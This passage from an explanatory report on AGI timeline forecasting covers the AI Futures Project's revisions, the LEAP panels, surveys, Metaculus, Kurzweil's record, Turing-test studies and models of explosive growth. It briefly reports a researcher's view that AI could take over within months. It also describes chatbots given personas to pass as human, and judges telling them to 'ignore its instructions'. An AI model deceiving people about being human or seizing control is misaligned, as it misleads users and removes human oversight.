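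The AI Futures Project accepted much of this criticism in August 2026. It called the reliance on time horizons a huge weakness, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. It therefore added two other ways to date the automated coder. The one it prefers uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

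log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028, but the date depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the uplift was 1.04, from a METR study that may have missed the people whom AI helped most. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported, moves it to September 2027. His doubling time also relies partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure is a median for heavy users of Claude and the second is an average from a later survey, so they are not strictly comparable.

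The other new method uses revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much a leading AI company will earn when it has an automated coder, then work out when revenue will reach that level. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence, but it is a fairly weak one because the same people chose the key values for each method. They acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

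Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and became slightly earlier in August. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### The November revision

The AI Futures team revised its forecasts again on 10 November, five days after METR reported on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR estimated from Anthropic's own index that the pace was 1.9 times what it had been, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumed that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, because 80%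 of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7.

They now all think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The update is mainly about SAR, not the automated coder. But AI research includes coding, so an automated coder should arrive no later than SAR, and their medians for it should also be in 2027 or earlier.

| Method | Date for SAR |
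|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

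The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks because most of the methods use data from Anthropic. The last date also relies on a few unusual runs of a model that had just made a bad forecast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, so few simulations matched it. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the forecast was wrong but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave a later date because AI's contribution was then growing more slowly.

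METR's estimate is very uncertain. If the true figure is 1.3, the low end of its range, the part due to AI would be only about 1.24. Sarma and colleagues had already warned that influential models of this kind lacked independent validation, and outsiders cannot check the most important new input because of Anthropic's redactions.

The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although the forecasters want companies to do so. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that a small change in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the date in an exponential forecast.

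## Forecasting panels and the disagreement over dates (2022 to 2026)

Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while the latest AI Impacts survey gives 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for machines that can do every job. These dates differ partly because the forecasts are about different events and partly because they come from different people. Forecasting panels make it easier to separate these causes, because their organisers repeatedly ask several kinds of people the same questions and ask for their reasons.

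### How a panel differs from a survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and plans to run it for three years (*Introducing LEAP*). LEAP recruits from several professions, whereas AI Impacts invites people who have published at AI venues. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. LEAP also put the same questions to 1,022 members of the public and 58 *superforecasters*, people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

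This mixture exists because no group has all the relevant skills. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that someone can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events a few months or years away, and that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented technology decades away.

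A one-off survey can reach far more people than a panel. In 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses 4,260 responses. The team deliberately didn't ask for dates or probabilities, which they think hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. That criticism is fair for a headline median, but less fair for a panel that publishes the spread of answers and the reasons behind them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of such reasons in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

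LEAP releases a new set of questions roughly every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* used the fourth set, on AI research, to test the idea that AI improving AI would cause an explosion of capabilities. The ninth set, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracies, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

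Surveying the same people again also shows whether they have changed their minds, whereas a difference between two separate samples might only reflect who replied. In the first and eighth waves, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 74% of the participants changed their rating by no more than one level.

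Tournaments and forecasting websites also score their participants. Under one common rule, the *Brier score*, a forecaster who gives an event a probability *p* gets a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Suppose that she privately thinks the chance is 60%:

penalty she expects if she reports 60% = 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

penalty she expects if she reports 90% = 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

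Forecasters who are rewarded for accuracy do best by reporting what they believe. This works well for questions about next year, but nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster.

Some LEAP questions also have no objective answer, so the panelists' votes settle them. One question described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say each scenario best matched reality. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected its report after critics, including titotal, objected. The difference matters because a panelist who expects a scenario to get 30% of the votes may be almost certain that another scenario will get more.

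### What debate did and did not change

In 2022 the institute had tested whether argument could bring forecasters closer to agreement. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, describes its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophes. They deliberated in four stages and were rewarded for accuracy and for giving reasons that persuaded others. One question was whether the world economy would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in any year before 2100, a way to ask about transformative AI without defining intelligence.

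Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of debate. This suggests they didn't disagree only because some of them hadn't heard the best arguments. Sarma and colleagues suggest that skill at short-range forecasting may not transfer to such questions. That could be true, but persistent disagreement doesn't show which side was wrong. Unlike a poll, the debate did produce a written record of each side's case.

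The institute then brought together 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the concerned group, all of them experts in the subject, gave an existential catastrophe caused by AI a 20% chance by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. These figures don't show how opinion is spread among experts in general, but they do allow a test of whether the two sides disagreed about dates or about danger:

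chance of catastrophe by 2100 = chance of powerful AI by 2100 × chance that it then causes a catastrophe

Even if the concerned group was certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 and the sceptics gave it only a 10% chance, the second factor would be 20% for the concerned group and 1.2% for the sceptics. The sceptics probably gave arrival a higher chance than that, since the median superforecaster on LEAP later put AGI before 2100 at 80%, although the people and the definition may differ. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about what powerful AI would do, and agreeing on a date would have left most of the gap between their forecasts.

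### The dates side by side

LEAP first asked for AGI dates in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the definition requires a system on commercial sale that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
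- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who takes part. Its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Its two main questions cover "weakly general" AI and the first general AI system, and the second includes a robotics test. Both are settled by specific tests, which Sarma and colleagues think makes the dates earlier than a broader definition would. In July 2026, the site listed August 2028 for the weaker system and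 October 2032 for the stronger one.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the results of an earlier survey in which its readers could submit forecasts about 2025. Participants also predicted when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task, with a median of 2030.

Company leaders usually name earlier dates and seldom attach a probability. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects other leaders' forecasts. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI expected human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months of February 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and Elon Musk had moved his date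 from 2025 to 2026. The article gives the 2023 AI Impacts survey's date as 2040 instead of 2047, so its other figures may also be unreliable.

Other leaders avoid dates. AFP reporter Barfield quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as writing in early 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Mark Zuckerberg said much the same about superintelligence, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

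Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at Darmstadt, told Fortune (2025) that businesses had made big investments that "have to pay off". This is a good reason not to treat the companies' forecast dates and spending as independent evidence. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a date wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

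The best-known sceptics don't necessarily give very late dates. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models that predict one word after another will never reach human level, because they lack a model of the world, sensory experience and the ability to plan. But in October 2024 he thought human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Taken literally, that is well before the LEAP experts' median. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that deep learning can reach human level, seems more interested in attacking other people's dates than in giving his own. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* quotes him as calling *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo".

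| Forecast | What has to exist | Collected | Who answered | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | AI researchers, 1,580 in the whole survey | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | The same for every occupation | December 2024 | The same survey | 2098 |
| AI Futures Project readers | AI better than people at every cognitive task | For the 2025 survey | 413 forecasters in the whole survey | 2030 |
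| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system that passes the easier tests | July 2026 | About 1,800 users | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system that passes harder tests, including robotics | July 2026 | About 1,900 users | 2032 |
| LEAP experts | AGI on sale, non-physical work only | April–May 2026 | Expert panelists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters on the panel | 2047, if before 2100 |
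| Cybernews poll | AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | October 2026 | 103 researchers | 2029–2031 (median answer) |
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | The forecast's authors | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI |
| Hassabis | AGI | Early 2026 | One company leader | 2030 |
| LeCun | Human-level AI | October 2024 | One sceptic | No 50% year; "several years if not a decade" |

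### From a conditional date to an unconditional one

The LEAP dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. To get the overall chance of AGI by 2050, we have to multiply the chance that it arrives this century by the chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The median expert's conditional chances of AGI, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, therefore become unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives a year of about 2057.

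These results are exact only for someone who holds the median view on both questions. If the panelists most confident that AGI will arrive this century also expect it earliest, the panel's median chance by 2050 could differ from 40%. To find that median, the institute would have to multiply each panelist's two answers and then take the median of the products.

### How much comes from definitions, timing and people

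The definition used can shift a forecast by decades. The forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL are 56 years apart, although those for the two questions on Metaculus are only about four years apart.

But a stricter definition doesn't always produce a later date. LEAP's definition of AGI is looser than the definition of HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people, yet LEAP's date is eight years later, or about fifteen without the condition. One possible reason is that LEAP asks about occupations, as the FAOL question does. LEAP also dates AGI to when most panelists will agree that it exists, which could be some time after a company has built it.

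Forecasts depend more on when they are made than they used to. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and by 10 November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027. He changed his mind because of METR's report on Anthropic, which came out six months after the LEAP panelists had given their dates. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many others revised their timelines that month. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz warns that people were giving dates for different milestones, and that some may have overreacted.

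Profession seems to make less difference to forecasts than one might expect. On LEAP, superforecasters dated AGI only three years earlier than experts did. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a separate study by Karger and colleagues, in which 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public assessed three scenarios for 2030. The groups gave fairly similar answers on average, with the superforecasters somewhat more cautious, but people within each group disagreed widely.

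People's existing interest in AI may matter more. The AI Futures readers gave a median of 2030, about 27 years before the LEAP experts' unconditional date. The readers' definition was at least as demanding about cognitive ability, but it set no limit on cost and didn't require the system to be on sale. These two differences might explain a few years of the gap, but hardly all of it.

Samotsvety (2023), a team of successful forecasters, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. They defined AGI as a system that could pass as human to determined judges when compared with a person from the top 5% who could consult experts. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* argued that surveying people who worry about AI probably also favours people who expect AGI soon. The same may apply to Samotsvety, whose members are unusually interested in AI. People who follow AI closely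 may also know more about it, so their forecasts aren't necessarily biased. But because of this selection, adding more respondents from the same community won't make a forecast much more reliable.

### What is left when the question is the same

Some disagreement remains even when people answer the same question at the same time. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from differences between people. In the second wave, for instance, they asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. "Substantially help" is a little vague, but probably not enough to explain such a gap.

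Forecasters could agree about the next few years of software tests and still be decades apart on AGI, because they disagree about what reliable performance on software tasks would lead to. The median LEAP expert expects that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Both then allow roughly another twenty years before AGI. The AI Futures team, by contrast, expects automated software work to speed up AI research, and therefore everything else, within a year or two.

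Researchers also disagree about whether human-level AI needs a breakthrough. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 people for the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the gaps that the accompanying expert panel saw, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and causal reasoning. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, so its list is now old. Sarma and colleagues give the opposing argument that performance has improved predictably as companies added computing power and data, and that there is no principled reason for this to stop at any particular point.

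The more recent Cybernews poll suggests that researchers who think AGI requires a breakthrough don't always expect a long wait. According to Playtech, 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% thought it already existed or would exist within five years. Those shares are 54 and 68 of the 103 respondents, so at least 19 gave both answers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough.

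The effect of including physical work is harder to assess. A forecaster who expects robots to lag far behind software should give a much later date for HLMI than for AGI as LEAP defines it. The published median for HLMI is instead earlier than the one for AGI, but the two medians come from different people, asked sixteen months apart. LEAP could measure the effect by asking half its panel about non-physical work and the other half about all work.

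Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists, and 23 of the 103 people in the Cybernews poll said it does. Forecasts of future progress cannot settle whether today's systems qualify. LEAP's question would stay open until more than half of its panel agreed that AGI exists, so agreement from a fifth would not resolve it.

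## How the predictions have fared by late 2026

Nobody can yet tell whether 2042 is an accurate forecast for HLMI. But some predicted dates for human-level AI have already passed, and forecasters have made many smaller predictions that people can check, from computers in clothing to medals in mathematics.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for patterns in a database of 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if a prediction gave a range and the median answer if it reported a poll. He classed 62 of them as expert and 33 as the work of journalists, writers and other amateurs.

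Experts and amateurs both favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 amateur ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no visible difference. They also found little support for the popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

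The experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong. But the data can't show whether experts were more accurate than amateurs. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong. Those predictions were also fairly short-range, since a forecast made in 1960 for 2050 could not yet have failed. The two groups chose the favoured range at similar rates, but with only 33 amateur predictions, a difference of fifteen percentage points could have gone undetected.

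The database contains only what people chose to publish, and Armstrong's method gives a whole poll the same weight as one person's remark. The 67 answers to Michie's poll, most of them cautious, would count as one prediction. Recording a prediction as a single year can also misrepresent it. AI Impacts (2015) reanalysed the same data and pointed out that a person who says AI will not exist by 2050 has given only a lower limit, and may also think 2065 is too early.

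Always predicting AI in twenty years is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks a breakthrough has a 3.4% chance of happening each year. The chance of no breakthrough in twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so her median forecast is twenty years away. If nothing happens for a decade and she sees no reason to change the 3.4%, her median will still be twenty years away.

Armstrong and Sotala's argument about feedback is more convincing than their statistics. People become good at judgements they make repeatedly and whose results they soon learn, as weather forecasters do. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive do so a few times in a career, and most never learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that mainly takes time and money, which managers can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new idea, which nobody can. Forecasters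 who extend a hardware trend treat AI as the first kind of work, so they have to show that it needs no new idea.

### Who marks Kurzweil's predictions

Critics have unusually good material for checking Kurzweil's forecasts because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He added the first two groups to get 86%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* discusses an earlier count, in which he credited himself with 102 out of 108.

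Armstrong found the existing assessments unsatisfactory and recruited volunteers. *Assessing Kurzweil* gives the results for nine people who worked with him directly and for a second group that a colleague organised on a volunteering website. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers. The percentages for that round come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

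| Who graded | Year predicted | Number of predictions | True or nearly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The easiest part of the gap to measure comes from Kurzweil, who doesn't count a prediction as false if it comes true a few years late. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. IBM was building one for 2012, so he thought it wrong to call the prediction false. He used his Turing test bet to defend this rule. If a computer first passed in 2033, he would lose the money but still consider his view of the future essentially correct, because his critics expected it to take centuries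 or never happen.

This is a fair reply to someone who says "never", but a poor way to score a date, since he set no limit on how late an event could be. He also argued that the book's predictions were for decades, not particular years, yet he told Fortune (2017) that 78% had been correct "exactly to the year". Still, the rule covers only 12 predictions, and if they were not counted as correct, his score would be 78%, far above the 42% that the first volunteers gave him.

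Most of the gap must therefore come from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, and his evidence included music players worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also marked correct his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, because he counted cameras and music players as computers. Words such as "commonly" and "computer" allow these readings, but a reader in 1999 would probably have expected something more impressive.

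The graders also divided the text differently. One volunteer complained that Armstrong had split a sentence about roads into a false prediction, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and a true but trivial one, that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Splitting can also lower Kurzweil's score, because one wrong assumption may make a series of statements false. Other commenters suspected that volunteers had marked some predictions false because they didn't know the products existed.

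Neither percentage measures skill very well, since nobody knows how an ordinary well-informed person would have done in 1999. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance for such specific claims, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems right. The 2019 predictions were less accurate than the 2009 ones, partly because Kurzweil expected convincing virtual reality, including touch, to be widely used. One commenter noticed that Kurzweil's software predictions had done better than those about hardware and biology, and that several had come true only shortly before 2019. This gives mild support to his 2029 date for human-level AI, which depends on software, but less to his prediction of brain implants in the 2030s.

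### The Turing test and the 2029 date

Turing predicted that computers would succeed at the imitation game by about 2000, and this came true about 25 years late. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

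| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang, usually replied in fewer than five words and did not pretend to know much. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 in this role picked the real person 27% of the time, worse than guessing. They did much better against ELIZA, so they were not choosing at random.

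Turing thought 10⁹ binary digits of storage would be enough. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers. Even at eight binary digits each, they take up more than 3 × 10¹² digits, about three thousand times his figure. A much smaller program might also succeed, but nobody has shown that one can.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. When they had a bot, they identified it only 60% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed the Turing test in Finland. In June 2026, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported the news in the magazine The Week.

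None of this settles the bet with Kapor, because its interviews last two hours, while the games in Jones and Bergen's study lasted five minutes. A shy teenager persona that answers in five words may be convincing for a few minutes, but a judge with two hours could ask it to explain a joke and describe a quarrel with a friend, then return to both an hour later. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions, and experienced judges would try both.

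Luck could also matter, since there are only three judges. If the computer has a chance *p* of convincing each one, independently of the others, its chance of convincing the necessary two or more in one trial is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If *p* is 73%, the result is 82%, and if *p* is 30%, it is still 22%. Nobody knows what *p* would be after two hours, and the computer would also have to pass the ranking test.

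The bet appears to be open, with no public sign that anyone has held a session. Under the rules Kurzweil published, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, doesn't have to run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. In October 2025 forecasters on Metaculus put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%, on a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. At the same time, the median date on a question from Metaculus (2022) about a long test with well-informed, adversarial judges was May 2029, which implies a chance only a little above 50% by the end of that year. Either forecasters think the second test is harder, or the two groups disagree. Kurzweil still predicts 2029, though La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported in May 2026 that he thought the date might prove too cautious.

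Winning the bet would confirm only part of Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, which also covers everything else a person can do. METR, using evaluations it designed, and OpenAI, using its longer research tasks, found that the systems of late 2026 fall well short of that even in work on a computer.

### Surveys, panels and *AI 2027*

AI Impacts' surveys have the longest record of short-range forecasts by AI researchers. In 2016 respondents expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, and chatbots could do this by 2023. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. But respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop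 assistant by about 2022, and no robot could do so by then. Researchers were too pessimistic about writing and mathematics and too optimistic about a simple physical job, so their record doesn't justify making all their forecasts earlier or all of them later.

Forecasting panels have also underestimated progress in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Experts gave 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Brier penalty is 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its LEAP panel is also substantially underestimating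 progress.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, at least on the measures that could be quantified. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for that year and found that progress on those measures was about 65% as fast as in the story, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The story covers about 32 months, from its publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of the pace, the same events would take 49 months and end in about May 2029.

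That grading came before most of 2026, and progress has not clearly caught up with the story since. In the story, AI makes the leading company's research on algorithms 50% faster by early 2026. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen around the summer, and in September Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that progress was still several months behind the story. METR's estimate in November was higher, but too uncertain to show whether the gap had closed.

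### Why near milestones are weak evidence for a date

It is tempting to trust whoever predicted the last few years best. But a correct prediction favours one view over another only if the two views gave it different probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (probability under the early view ÷ probability under the late view)

Suppose one forecaster expects HLMI in the 2030s and another in the 2060s, and we initially think each is equally likely to be right. The first gives AI a 90% chance of passing a certain programming test next year, and the second gives it 70%. If AI passes, the odds for the early view rise by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, and its probability goes from 50% to 56%. Four such results would raise it to 73% if they were independent, but they seldom are, because one improvement in how companies train models can raise scores on many tests at once.

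Forecasters did disagree about the mathematics medal. The experts had given it almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had, which is evidence that the experts understood AI's progress in mathematics better. But it isn't clear what this implies for the date of human-level AI. On the later LEAP panel, superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than experts did, so trusting the experts because they did better on the medal would move the date later.

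The milestones that forecasters expect soon tend to be tasks that a computer can score, because those are the easiest to write into a survey. But high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also depends on the tasks where AI improves most slowly.

Events to which the two sides assign very different probabilities would provide stronger evidence. If an event had a 60% chance under the early view and a 5% chance under the late view, its occurrence would multiply the odds in favor of the early view by 12, raising that view's probability from 50% to 92%. Possible examples are an AI company whose research keeps accelerating while its staff and computing power stay fixed, a system that finishes month-long projects well enough to satisfy the people who use the results, and a robot that can work a nurse's shift in an unfamiliar hospital. The forecasters would have to agree in advance on what counts, or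 they would end up arguing about what the words mean, as Kurzweil and his graders did.

One such test is under way, since the AI Futures team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Suppose the team's view gives this a 60% chance and a slower view gives it 5%. If the system exists by the end of 2027, the odds favouring the team's view over the slower one rise twelvefold. If it doesn't, they fall by a factor of only about 2.4 (0.95 ÷ 0.4). They would fall even less if governments or companies had deliberately slowed AI development, because the team's forecast assumes that nobody does.

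## From arrival dates to jobs, wages and growth

If HLMI arrives in 2042, as the latest AI Impacts survey forecasts, the economy might look much the same in 2043, because the forecast covers only what machines will be able to do. To go from that date to mass unemployment or very fast growth, a forecaster needs at least five more assumptions:

- Cost: machines stay cheaper than workers even when every employer wants the same chips and robots.
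- Adoption: employers reorganise their work so that machines can do it.
- Physical capital: industry can build enough computers, robots and power stations.
- Regulation: governments let machines do the work.
- Demand: customers insist on a human for only a small part of what they buy.

Economists disagree about all five, so two of them can accept the same date for HLMI and expect very different economies.

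### How output could feed its own growth

The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether AI could push growth above 30% a year by 2100, enough to double the economy in less than three years. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, where Cotra had defined transformative AI by growth of about this size.

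The argument depends on an unusual feature of labor. A company can spend its profits on more machines, but it can't manufacture more people. If AI and robots could replace workers, it could buy more of those too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a simple model:

output = productivity × capital^β

Capital here means everything people can build, and β sets how much output rises when capital does. With a fixed number of human workers, β is about 0.3, so doubling capital multiplies output by 2^0.3, or 1.23. But if capital includes machines that can do the workers' jobs, doubling it is like copying every factory along with its staff, so β is about 1 and output doubles.

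Some of the extra output pays for research, which raises productivity. New ideas get harder to find, but an estimate for the US economy implies that doubling the research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Together, the two effects of doubling everything that people can build are:

with human workers: 2^0.3 × 2^0.32 ≈ 1.5

with machine workers: 2^1 × 2^0.32 ≈ 2.5

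In the human case, output less than doubles, so investment alone can't keep growth going. In the machine case, it more than doubles, which leaves more to invest in the next round, and growth speeds up. This is the feedback behind a fast takeoff, applied to the whole economy. It occurs as long as β is above 0.68, so growth can speed up even with some shortage of things that nobody can build, such as land.

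Davidson supports the argument with history. Economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. One explanation is a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as they got richer, which broke the loop, and growth there stopped accelerating. AI could restore the loop if extra output paid for extra AI researchers. This account is plausible, but the ancient figures are very uncertain, and most papers on long-run growth attribute the acceleration to a single change around the Industrial Revolution.

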